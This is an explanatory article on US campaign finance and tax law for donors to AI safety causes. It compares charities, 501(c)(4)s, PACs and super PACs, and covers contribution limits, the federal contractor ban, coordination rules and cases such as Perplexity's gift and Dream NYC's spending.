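# Individual donations to AI safety candidates, political committees and lobbying groups

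## The channels through which political money flows

Donors to AI safety politics want to influence what governments require of AI companies, so that powerful AI systems do not cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. In the United States, they can fund research, lobbying or election campaigns. Each has its own legal vehicles, and the choice of vehicle determines how much donors can give, whether the gift is tax-deductible and who can learn about it. The rules described below are US law, and the races are federal unless stated otherwise.

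Much of the money follows a fight over state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish how they manage risk and to report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both laws could be undone by preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A House proposal of June 2026 would have allowed preemption for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers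 propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). By late November the leading House bill was the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

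Lobbying and campaign money are both already part of the dispute over AI regulation. Pressure from technology companies and others led New York's governor to soften the RAISE Act that legislators had proposed, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Super PACs tied to investors in OpenAI spent heavily against Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of the act, when he ran for Congress. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

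### Charities, foundations and social welfare groups

In US tax law, a charity is an organization that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or take any part in a campaign for or against a candidate (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service). A charity that breaks either rule can lose its tax exemption and its donors' deductions.

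A charity may still publish research, testify when a legislature asks it to, and press an executive agency on matters other than legislation. An AI safety think tank can therefore send a regulator many pages of proposed rules under an existing statute without lobbying in the legal sense.

Tax law presumes that a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it shows that it has broad public support or activity, which makes it a public charity. A private foundation gets its money from few sources, usually one person, family or company, and faces stricter rules. It owes tax on any lobbying expenditure, while a public charity can spend a limited amount on lobbying untaxed. A foundation's annual return, which is public, names its large donors. A public charity gives its large donors' names to the tax authorities but may black them out of the public copy.

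The IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains that gifts to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, are generally not deductible as charitable contributions. But a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and lobbying can be its only activity if it serves the organization's social welfare purpose. It may also do election work, as long as this is not its primary activity.

The law doesn't specify how much election work that allows. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has indicated in the past that political activity should stay at or below 50 percent of the total. Others suggest 30 or 40 percent. Chung lists staff and volunteer time and the use of buildings and equipment among the things that count, along with money. Two court decisions have made the limit less clear. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a stricter test to a health care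 group, asking whether it had any substantial purpose other than social welfare. In September 2025 a district court found the IRS's standard on political activity unconstitutionally vague, but the ruling covers only the group that sued. The IRS can't easily clear this up because Congress has barred it from spending money on new rules.

A 501(c)(4) is a poor choice for a donor who wants a gift to go entirely to elections. Even on the generous reading, the group must spend roughly a dollar on other work for every dollar it spends on elections.

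### Campaigns, PACs and super PACs

A donation to a candidate's own campaign is known as hard money. The campaign can spend it on anything that helps elect the candidate, such as staff, travel, polling and advertisements in the candidate's voice. Federal law limits how much each donor may give per election, and the campaign must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

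The same agency oversees other groups once they become political committees. According to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a group becomes one when it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence a federal election and its major purpose is electing or nominating federal candidates. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, collects money from individuals, up to a yearly limit, and gives money to candidates, also within limits. PACs set up by companies and unions may ask only people associated with the sponsor for money. A PAC with no such sponsor may ask anyone, and is the kind an ordinary donor to AI safety would encounter.

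Super PACs date from two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate cannot corrupt the candidate. Accepting that reasoning removes the case for capping gifts to groups that only spend independently. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, on condition that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. The Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* specifies that foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give.

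Super PACs make independent expenditures, which the Federal Election Commission's *Making independent expenditures* defines as communications that expressly urge a clearly identified candidate's election or defeat and are made without consulting the candidate or a party. The test for coordination has three parts: who paid, what the communication contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. An advertisement is coordinated if a super PAC makes it at a candidate's request, or after a discussion in which the campaign shared plans that mattered to the advertisement. The spending then counts as a contribution and is subject to the ordinary caps. The Campaign Legal Center, which argues for tighter rules, calls illegal coordination common and says the FEC has never fined a super PAC for it.

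| Channel | Who may give, and how much | Deductible? | What it may do | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Anyone; no cap | Yes | Research and education; limited lobbying; no election work | Finances, without donors' names |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Usually one person, family or company; no cap | Yes | Grants and research; tax on any lobbying; no election work | Finances and large donors' names |
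| 501(c)(4) | Individuals and companies; no cap | No | Unlimited lobbying; some election work | Finances, generally without donors' names |
| Candidate campaign | Individuals and PACs; capped per election | No | Anything that helps elect the candidate | Spending, and donors above a low threshold |
| PAC | Mainly individuals; capped per year | No | Capped gifts to candidates; its own advertisements | Spending, and donors above a low threshold |
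| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, nonprofits; no cap | No | Unlimited independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates | Spending, and donors above a low threshold |

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor. The people who funded the nonprofit are not disclosed. Critics call this kind of election spending dark money.

### Three routes for $10,000

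Suppose that a donor has $10,000 for AI safety and is choosing between a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC. (One candidate could not take the whole sum: Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) puts the ceiling at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together.)

The charity might spend the money on a few weeks of a researcher's time to produce a policy briefing on how AI developers report accidents. It may give that briefing to a congressional office. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, describes a closely parallel case in which an organization writes a paper on a state's environmental problems, takes no view on any bill or proposal, and gives the paper to a state legislator. Under the regulation,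 this is not direct lobbying. A donor who itemizes deductions and pays a marginal tax rate of 24 percent would save up to $2,400 in tax. The charity would report the donor's name to the IRS because the gift is over $5,000, but could keep it from everyone else.

The 501(c)(4) could put the same sum toward a lobbyist's salary. If the position costs $200,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about two and a half weeks, during which the lobbyist might ask House members to write floor preemption into the FRONTIER Act. This is clearly direct lobbying, since the first example in the Treasury's rules is an employee who visits members of Congress to win support for a pending bill. The donor gets no deduction. The group reports the amount of the gift to the IRS but not the donor's name, which it must keep on file in case the IRS asks.

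The super PAC would spend the money on all or part of a campaign advertisement telling voters to elect a candidate who supports AI safeguards. The advertisement must say who paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. The donor again gets no deduction, and this time the donor's name appears in public filings.

Money can move between these channels in only one direction. The 501(c)(4) could pass some of its $10,000 to the super PAC, but the charity could not. The IRS may also treat a charity's grant to a group that lobbies as lobbying by the charity. A donor who makes a deductible gift in January and decides in September that an election matters more cannot redirect the money.

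### Lobbying, issue advertising and express advocacy

The tax rules and the election rules draw separate lines through political speech, and both depend heavily on wording.

The Treasury defines lobbying narrowly for charities that have opted into a fixed formula for their lobbying budgets. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator, or to an official involved in the legislation, that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication to the public that does the same and also encourages people to act, for instance by telling them to contact a legislator or by giving a phone number. An article that praises a pending bill without encouraging readers to act does not qualify. Charities outside the formula face a vaguer standard, and Chung notes that for them an appeal on general policy can count as lobbying even when it mentions no bill.

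Express advocacy covers explicit phrases such as "Smith for Congress" or "reject the incumbent", and any other message that a reasonable person could read only as urging a candidate's election or defeat. The FEC does not consider the author's intention. A message is not express advocacy if reasonable people could disagree about whether it is electoral.

Issue advertising is the remaining large channel. The Institute for Free Speech's *Rules for Political Advertising on Television and Radio* (2014) describes an issue advertisement as one that discusses political issues rather than specific candidates, and notes that federal law does not define the term. Such an advertisement may still name an officeholder, which blurs the distinction between issues and candidates.

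During the 2026 campaign, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI safeguards, ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer." It told voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, but did not tell them to vote for him.

The quoted wording is probably not express advocacy. The praise sounds somewhat electoral, but the request is for a phone call, and there was a policy reason to make one. Gottheimer had been a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI since December 2025, according to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The wording also doesn't look like grassroots lobbying in the narrow sense, because "AI safeguards" is not the name of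 a bill. In an example from the Treasury's rules, a pamphlet that asks readers to send their legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America" is not lobbying, because the slogan does not identify a particular proposal.

Whether the IRS would call the advertisement political activity is less clear. According to Transformer, it would not necessarily count, because it does not directly tell viewers how to vote. That conclusion seems about right, because the IRS looks at all the circumstances. But a 2007 IRS ruling lists approval of a candidate's positions and closeness to an election among the signs of campaign intervention, so a charity would be rash to run the same script.

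The same advertisement can be regulated differently depending on when it runs. A broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a federal candidate and reaches the relevant voters within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary, is an "electioneering communication", as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Express Advocacy* explains, and is subject to FEC disclosure rules. If a candidate's campaign helps with an advertisement that names the candidate and runs in the district in the last 90 days before the election, the FEC can treat the cost as a contribution.

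These distinctions determine what a restricted donation can pay for. Anthropic, the AI company, gave money to Public First Action on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. That money cannot pay for an advertisement with the words "vote for Gottheimer", but it could arguably pay for one that praises the congressman and gives voters a reason to call him.

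## Why charities and foundations leave this work to individuals

Anthropic chose to restrict what its gift to Public First Action could pay for, but charities and private foundations are restricted by law. The legal limits are looser than donors often assume, and large funders are sometimes more cautious than the law requires. An individual donor who wants to pay for work that nobody else will fund needs to know which work the law prevents these funders from supporting and which they avoid out of caution.

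### What a charity may do

The ban on election work applies to every 501(c)(3), including private foundations, and the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* calls it absolute. It covers gifts to a campaign fund and public statements for or against a candidate. A charity may still hold forums, publish voter guides and register voters if it favors no candidate. It could invite every candidate for a House seat to answer questions about AI regulation, but could not then tell its supporters whose answers were best.

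Public charities may lobby as long as it isn't a "substantial" part of what they do, but the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that there is little guidance on how much counts as substantial. Charities complained, and in 1976 Congress gave them the option of a limit set by a fixed formula instead. A public charity opts in by filing a one-page form under section 501(h) of the tax code.

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. A charity may spend on lobbying:

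- 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes in a year
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, up to a total lobbying budget of $1 million

For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the lobbying limit is $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000, or $250,000. Only a quarter of that, $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

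A budget of $250,000 would pay for one lobbyist at $200,000 a year and leave $50,000 for expenses. That is a lot for a small charity, especially since most policy research doesn't count as lobbying. But the cap rises slowly. If the same charity spent another $1 million, it could put only $50,000 more into lobbying. The cap stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, so a charity that spends $40 million can't spend any more on lobbying than one that spends $17 million.

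### What a private foundation may pay for

Private foundations can't use the 501(h) formula. Section 4945 of the tax code taxes any money they spend on lobbying or on influencing a particular election (U.S. Code, *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, 2018).

Suppose a foundation hires a firm for $100,000 to lobby on the FRONTIER Act. The foundation owes a 20 percent tax, or $20,000, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes another 5 percent, or $5,000. The foundation must then correct the mistake, mainly by recovering as much of the money as it can. If it doesn't, it owes a further $100,000, and a manager who refused to agree to the correction can owe up to $20,000. The IRS exempts managers who relied on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer. Few foundations would lobby at this price, so the tax works much like a ban.

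Foundations can fund advocacy, although people who know about these taxes sometimes say they cannot. In a letter to a charity that wanted to clear up such misconceptions, the IRS (2004) confirmed that a foundation may give a public charity that lobbies general support, which is money the charity decides how to use. The foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, which the letter defines as agreeing with the charity, orally or in writing, that it will use the money that way. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

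A foundation may also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, if its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI incident reporting, with $150,000 of it for lobbying, one foundation can give up to $350,000. The letter adds that a foundation need not consider where the rest comes from. Two foundations could therefore give $250,000 each and cover the whole project, lobbying included, without owing tax. If the charity lobbies more than it had budgeted, a foundation still owes no tax on that year's grant, but it may have reason to doubt the next year's budget.

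Foundations may also pay for policy work that the law doesn't count as lobbying, such as contact with regulators and nonpartisan research, even when the research concerns a particular bill.

Foundations do use this freedom on AI. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled philanthropic fund that gave $500,000 to the AI Now Institute for policy research and $500,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work that includes advocacy. But according to *Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide from Alliance for Justice, an association that advises nonprofits on advocacy law, many funders ban lobbying in their project grants for fear that the IRS would otherwise consider the money earmarked for it. The IRS letter requires such a clause only when the grantee is not a public charity.

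A foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) only for work that a charity could do, and Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains that even then the money can't pay for lobbying or voter registration. The foundation has to check the group's record, sign an agreement that rules out these uses, collect annual reports and report on the grant to the IRS. The Treasury regulation *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* also requires the group to keep the money in a separate fund.

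Such a grant can still help a lobbying group indirectly. If a 501(c)(4) spends $400,000 a year on research and $600,000 on lobbying, a foundation can pay for the research, and the group can move the money it had been spending on research into lobbying. But the foundation can cover no more than the $400,000, so the group must find the $600,000 elsewhere.

### Donor-advised funds

Individual donors can face similar limits on money they have already given away. Many keep it in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and recommends grants later.

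The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* explains that donor-advised funds can give freely to most public charities, but can't give to individuals or to any organization for a non-charitable purpose. A grant to a 501(c)(4) requires the same kind of oversight as a foundation grant, and if a grant breaks these rules, the charity that holds the fund owes a 20 percent tax.

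Treasury and the IRS proposed more detailed rules in the Federal Register (2023). These would explicitly state that lobbying and campaign work are not charitable purposes, so a grant to a 501(c)(4) for either would be taxable. They would also treat a planned chain of grants as a single grant, so a donor could not send money to a forbidden recipient through a cooperative charity. The rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*.

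Donor-advised funds still give to charities with political interests. *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) found that they give to politically engaged charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other sources. The paper counts a charity as politically engaged if the charity lobbies or has an affiliate that supports campaigns. The finding doesn't show how much of the money paid for lobbying, but it suggests that a charity that lobbies can expect to raise money from donor-advised funds. A 501(c)(4) that needs money to pay lobbyists can't expect to raise it from these funds.

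### What funders avoid by choice

A very rich donor can avoid most of these rules by giving up the deduction. Section 4945 applies to private foundations, so a funder organized as an ordinary company, usually a limited liability company, does not owe the tax and can pay for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying or give to a super PAC. Other funders keep a foundation for deductible grants and set up their own 501(c)(4) for the rest. Funders with either arrangement who decide not to pay for lobbying do so mostly as a matter of judgment.

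Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded at least one lobbying group. Its announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, describes a 2024 grant of $3 million over two years to the group of that name, a 501(c)(4), for general support. A private foundation that made an unrestricted grant like this would risk the tax, so either the money came from a source other than a private foundation or the grant carried conditions that the announcement leaves out.

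This example is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation* announces a grant of the same size and length to a similarly named nonprofit that does policy research and education. These may be two grants, or one grant under two names. If they are the same grant, the money may have gone to research and education, which a foundation could have funded anyway.

Concern about reputation probably explains some of the reluctance. A funder that pays for a fight with particular companies or lawmakers becomes associated with it, and so may the researchers it supports, who often need to work with both parties. Funders also worry about government retaliation. Steptoe cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration wanted to put allies in the IRS's criminal division to pursue left-leaning groups and Democratic donors. The firm advises tax-exempt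 organizations to prepare for more audits and investigations. A foundation with hundreds of grantees has more to lose from an audit than a person who gives $10,000.

Funders also stop supporting policy groups that they could legally keep funding. Open Philanthropy lists a $423,500 "exit grant" to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank. The list doesn't include a reason for the exit, but no tax rule would have required Open Philanthropy to stop funding policy research.

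### What the deduction is worth

The obvious cost of giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity is the lost tax deduction. Bloomberg Government's *Do Tax Rules Still Favor Charity Over Social Welfare Donations?* (2025) describes two changes that have reduced this cost since the start of 2026. Donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their yearly charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income. Each dollar of itemized deductions also now saves people in the top tax bracket 35 cents of tax instead of 37.

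A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can't deduct the first $25,000, which falls below the floor. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves the donor 35 percent of that amount, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. The donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) for the same cost, since that gift is not deductible. Under the 2025 rules, the charitable gift would have cost $630,000.

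The fair comparison is therefore between $1 million for the charity and $658,750 for the 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) is the better choice only if it does more than about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar. The table shows the same calculation for some other donors. It counts only federal income tax and assumes that they give cash and make no other charitable gifts that year.

| Donor | Gift to charity | Tax saved | 501(c)(4) gift at the same cost | Good per dollar the 501(c)(4) must do, relative to the charity |
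|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million income, itemizes | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 times |
| $5 million income, itemizes | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | The same |
| $200,000 income, itemizes, 24% bracket | $10,000 | $2,160 | $7,840 | 1.28 times |
| Single, takes the standard deduction, 24% bracket | $10,000 | $240 | $9,760 | 1.02 times |

The second donor saves no tax because the whole gift is below the $25,000 floor. But the floor applies to the year's total giving, so if this donor had already given $25,000 to a university that year, the next $20,000 would be fully deductible and would save $7,000.

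Most taxpayers take the standard deduction. Since 2026 they have been able to deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple filing together. Beyond that amount, a gift to a charity costs them as much as a gift to a 501(c)(4).

Capital gains tax also affects the comparison when donors give appreciated stock. State income tax can widen the financial gap between charitable and political gifts, and so can an employer that matches only gifts to charities. But the tax difference is small compared with the differences some people see between the causes themselves. One adviser to AI safety donors has estimated that gifts to candidates do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. If that is right, the difference would far outweigh any deduction.

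### Where individual money is hardest to replace

If a research charity and a lobbying group organized as a 501(c)(4) each lose a $50,000 donation, the charity can ask a foundation or a donor with money in a donor-advised fund to replace it. The lobbying group can't use either source to pay its lobbyists, so it has to rely on individuals, companies such as Anthropic, and the few large funders willing to give without a deduction. This is the main argument for sending individual donations to 501(c)(4)s. It also applies to election spending, which 501(c)(3) money can't pay for at all.

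The argument assumes that someone else would fund the charity. That is plausible for a well-known research group, since AI safety research organizations have received single grants in the tens of millions of dollars. It is less plausible for 501(c)(3) charities that campaign in public about the risks of AI, such as PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and Palisade Research, which publicizes dangerous AI behavior. Some donors who follow the field say that such groups, too, are short of money, because most big funders don't like this kind of advocacy. If they are right, a group's access to funding depends more on whether it does research or advocacy than on whether it is a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4).

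Supporters of the original argument reply that these charities can at least apply to foundations and donor-advised funds. One large funder that changed its mind could fill the funding gap within months, whereas a foundation that came to favor lobbying still couldn't pay a 501(c)(4) to do it.

The reply is correct about the law, but a donation's marginal effect depends on what other funders will do, not just what the law allows. A charity that every foundation has turned down is as short of money as a lobbying group that foundations are not allowed to fund. The legal argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer the 501(c)(4) to a research charity that large funders already like, but only a weak reason to prefer it to an advocacy charity that they avoid. In the second case, the tax deduction could reasonably lead a large donor to choose the charity.

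## What the law lets an individual donor do

Federal law limits how much an individual can give to candidates, parties and ordinary PACs, and bars some people from putting any money into elections. Both kinds of rule affect people who work in AI, some of whom live in the United States on work visas or work for companies that sell to the government.

### Contribution limits

The Federal Election Commission published these limits on what an individual could give in 2025 and 2026:

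| Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election |
| A PAC | $5,000 per year |
| A state party and its local committees, combined | $10,000 per year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 per year |
| Each of a national party's special accounts, for conventions, legal disputes and buildings | $132,900 per year |
| A super PAC | None |

An individual can give a candidate up to $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Yearly limits reset each January, so a donor could give a national party committee $44,300 in 2025 and another $44,300 in 2026, an example from the law firm Perkins Coie. Spouses have separate limits even if only one has an income, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for party committees*, so a couple could give one candidate $14,000.

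Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the candidate limit applied through November 3, 2026. The FEC adjusts this limit and the national party limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, so donors to 2028 campaigns should check the new figures. The $5,000 PAC limit doesn't rise with inflation.

The Supreme Court struck down overall limits in *McCutcheon v. FEC* in 2014, so a donor can give the maximum to any number of candidates. Some employees of AI companies do roughly that. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that the median gift from an Anthropic employee to a campaign was $3,500, the limit for one election. The largest donor among these employees had given more than $146,000 by the end of March 2026. Giving that much would require at least 21 candidates, since a donor can give each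 one at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined.

A campaign may accept money for the general election before the primary, but it must keep enough cash to refund it. If the candidate loses the primary, the campaign has 60 days to refund general-election gifts or get the donors' permission to redesignate them for another election. A redesignated gift counts toward the limit for that election. A donor who gave the full $7,000 has reached the primary limit, so the $3,500 given for the general election can't pay primary debts, though it could go toward a later campaign.

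Since 1976 the Supreme Court has let Congress limit gifts to candidates, reasoning that a large gift could be payment for an official favor. Gifts to super PACs have no limit because the courts held in *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* that independent spending doesn't carry this risk.

Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, could give no more than $7,000 to Alex Bores's House campaign. But by the end of March 2026 he had given $290,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

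### Who may not give

Foreign nationals may not give to federal, state or local campaigns, directly or indirectly. Mentes explains in *Can a PAC Accept Contributions From Foreign Citizens?* that lawful permanent residents (green card holders) are exempt. An AI researcher on a work visa can't give a candidate even $10, despite years of paying US taxes. LexBlog notes that the ban also covers control over political money, so the same researcher should not help a PAC choose which candidates to support.

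A visa holder may still pay for lobbying, because lobbying isn't election work. But a 501(c)(4) may do both, so a visa holder who gives to one should get its written agreement not to spend the money on elections.

Corporations may not give to candidates or to ordinary PACs. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* gives the example of an incorporated grocery store, whose owner must give from a personal account. A corporation can set up a PAC for its employees to fund, as Anthropic did in April 2026, and it can give unlimited sums to super PACs. The FEC applies the corporate rules to a limited liability company that files its taxes as a corporation. If the company files as a partnership, its gifts count against both its own limit and its partners' limits.

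No one may give in another person's name. A donor who has reached the limit for a candidate can't hand a friend $3,500 to pass on, and an employer can't use bonuses to repay employees for their gifts. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC* says it is also illegal to help someone do this or to knowingly accept such a gift.

### Federal contractors and the Perplexity gift

A person or company with a federal contract may not give to federal candidates, parties, PACs or super PACs. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, the ban starts when the agency asks for proposals or when negotiations begin, whichever comes first. It ends when the work is complete or the negotiations are over, whichever comes later. State and local elections are exempt.

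Despite the ban, a contractor's employees and spouse may give their own money. OpenAI has an agreement to offer discounted software to federal agencies, but its president, Greg Brockman, can give personally to Leading the Future, the main super PAC network opposed to strict AI regulation.

People who hold federal contracts in their own names can't give to any federal candidate or super PAC until the contracts end, even from savings. This ban covers, for example, a researcher at an AI safety think tank who also advises a federal agency under a personal consulting contract. A colleague whose salary comes from the think tank's own federal contract can give normally.

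Companies have an easier way around the ban. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company and federal contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity, Perplex AI.

Perplexity itself could legally have given the money only before the ban applied to it. Fortune (2025) named it among the super PAC's backers in August 2025. The next month, Perplexity said it was in active discussions with federal officials about selling to agencies, as Government Executive (2025) reported. If those discussions counted as negotiations, the ban already applied. HigherGov's *Perplexity Ai* lists a contract running from October 2025 to October 2030, under which agencies can place orders. The Small Business Administration placed one worth up to $7.6 million in June 2026, according to HigherGov's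 *Delivery Order 47QACA26F0268* (2026).

Using a separate entity follows a precedent involving the oil company Chevron. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, and several environmental groups complained to the FEC that Chevron had given to a super PAC while holding federal contracts. The FEC dismissed the complaint by five votes to one. Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case, FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014) explains that Chevron Corporation made the gift, while the contractor was a subsidiary several layers of ownership below it. The FEC decided that the subsidiary's contracts did not make its parent a contractor.

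The Chevron decision may or may not protect Perplex AI. Chevron Corporation told the FEC that it sold no goods or services and got most of its money from its subsidiaries' dividends, according to the FEC's *MUR 6726 (Congressional Leadership Fund) Factual and Legal Analysis*. If Perplex AI likewise has its own money and no federal contracts, its gift was probably legal. If it merely passed on Perplexity's money, the gift could be an indirect contribution by a federal contractor or a contribution in another's name, both of which are illegal.

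Critics think the precedent makes the ban nearly useless. Public Citizen's co-president argued in the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) that any business can win contracts through one entity and donate through another. Connecticut's election regulator has rejected the reasoning the FEC accepted.

Fines for contractors that break the rule can be small. The FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC (17 percent of the gift) and the Hamilton Company $56,000 for a $300,000 gift (19 percent), according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*.

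### Coordination and Dream NYC

An advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all three parts of the FEC's test, which cover payment, content and conduct. It meets the content part if, for example, it expressly urges a vote for the candidate, reuses the campaign's own material, or names a House candidate and runs in that candidate's district during the 90 days before the election.

A request from the campaign, or a substantial discussion of its plans, is enough to meet the conduct part. So is any one of these:

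- The campaign agrees to the group's suggestion of an advertisement.
- The campaign is materially involved in decisions about the advertisement, such as its content, audience or timing.
- The group hires a vendor that worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days, and the vendor uses or passes on what it knows of the campaign's plans.
- Someone who left the campaign's staff in the previous 120 days does the same.

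A campaign and an outside group can coordinate without a formal agreement, but friendship, shared donors and a shared wish to win do not by themselves count as coordination. A group may also generally use what a campaign publishes, so campaigns post their preferred messages and target voters on their websites for super PACs to find, a practice called redboxing.

Dream NYC reported spending $1,100,089 between January 1 and June 3, 2026 (Dream NYC, *FEC Form 3X*, 2026). On June 8 it paid for $55,034 of mailers supporting Bores, which brought its reported independent spending on his primary to about $1.67 million (Dream NYC, 2026).

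Transformer reports that a government accountability group saw close ties between Dream NYC and the campaign and raised concerns about potentially illegal coordination. Dream NYC paid for the mailers, and they supported Bores about two weeks before the primary, so they easily meet the first two parts of the test. The remaining legal question is about conduct. Close ties could explain how Dream NYC might have learned the campaign's private plans, but a violation would require evidence that it did, or that the campaign asked for or helped with the advertising.

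Transformer's article includes no response from Dream NYC and does not mention a formal complaint. The FEC could not have ruled on one during the campaign because it had too few commissioners.

If a super PAC coordinates its spending with a candidate's campaign, that spending is an illegal contribution to the candidate. Donors who know both groups, especially those who raise money for the campaign, could cause this problem by passing the campaign's private plans to the super PAC.

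### Party spending after NRSC v. FEC

Political parties, unlike super PACs, may plan their spending with candidates. Federal law capped this coordinated spending in each general election until June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the caps in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case brought by Republican party committees and two candidates.

The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. In 2001 the Court had upheld the caps because they limited donors' undue influence on officeholders and stopped donors from evading the candidate limits by giving through a party. The Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent gifts in exchange for official acts, or the appearance of such exchanges. It held that other rules already deal with evasion. Individual limits remain, parties must disclose their donors,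 and a gift earmarked for a candidate counts toward that candidate's limit.

The decision makes parties more useful to donors who care mainly about which party wins. A donor can give $44,300 a year to a party's House campaign committee, and the committee can now spend any amount on advertisements that it plans with its candidates. The law firm Covington expects campaign spending power to shift toward the national parties (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026). Conventus Law (2026) expects more use of joint fundraising committees, which let candidates and parties raise money together.

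The ruling helps donors focused on AI safety only a little. A party picks races by its chances of winning seats. If a donor tells the party to spend a gift on a candidate who favors AI safeguards, or knows that it will spend a substantial part of the gift on that candidate, the gift counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate. The ruling also concerned general elections, so it doesn't help a candidate like Bores in a primary.

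### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC needs at least four of its six commissioners to issue rules, give binding advice or approve enforcement. It has lacked that quorum since May 1, 2025, according to the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). It has therefore been unable to approve enforcement at any time during the 2026 campaign.

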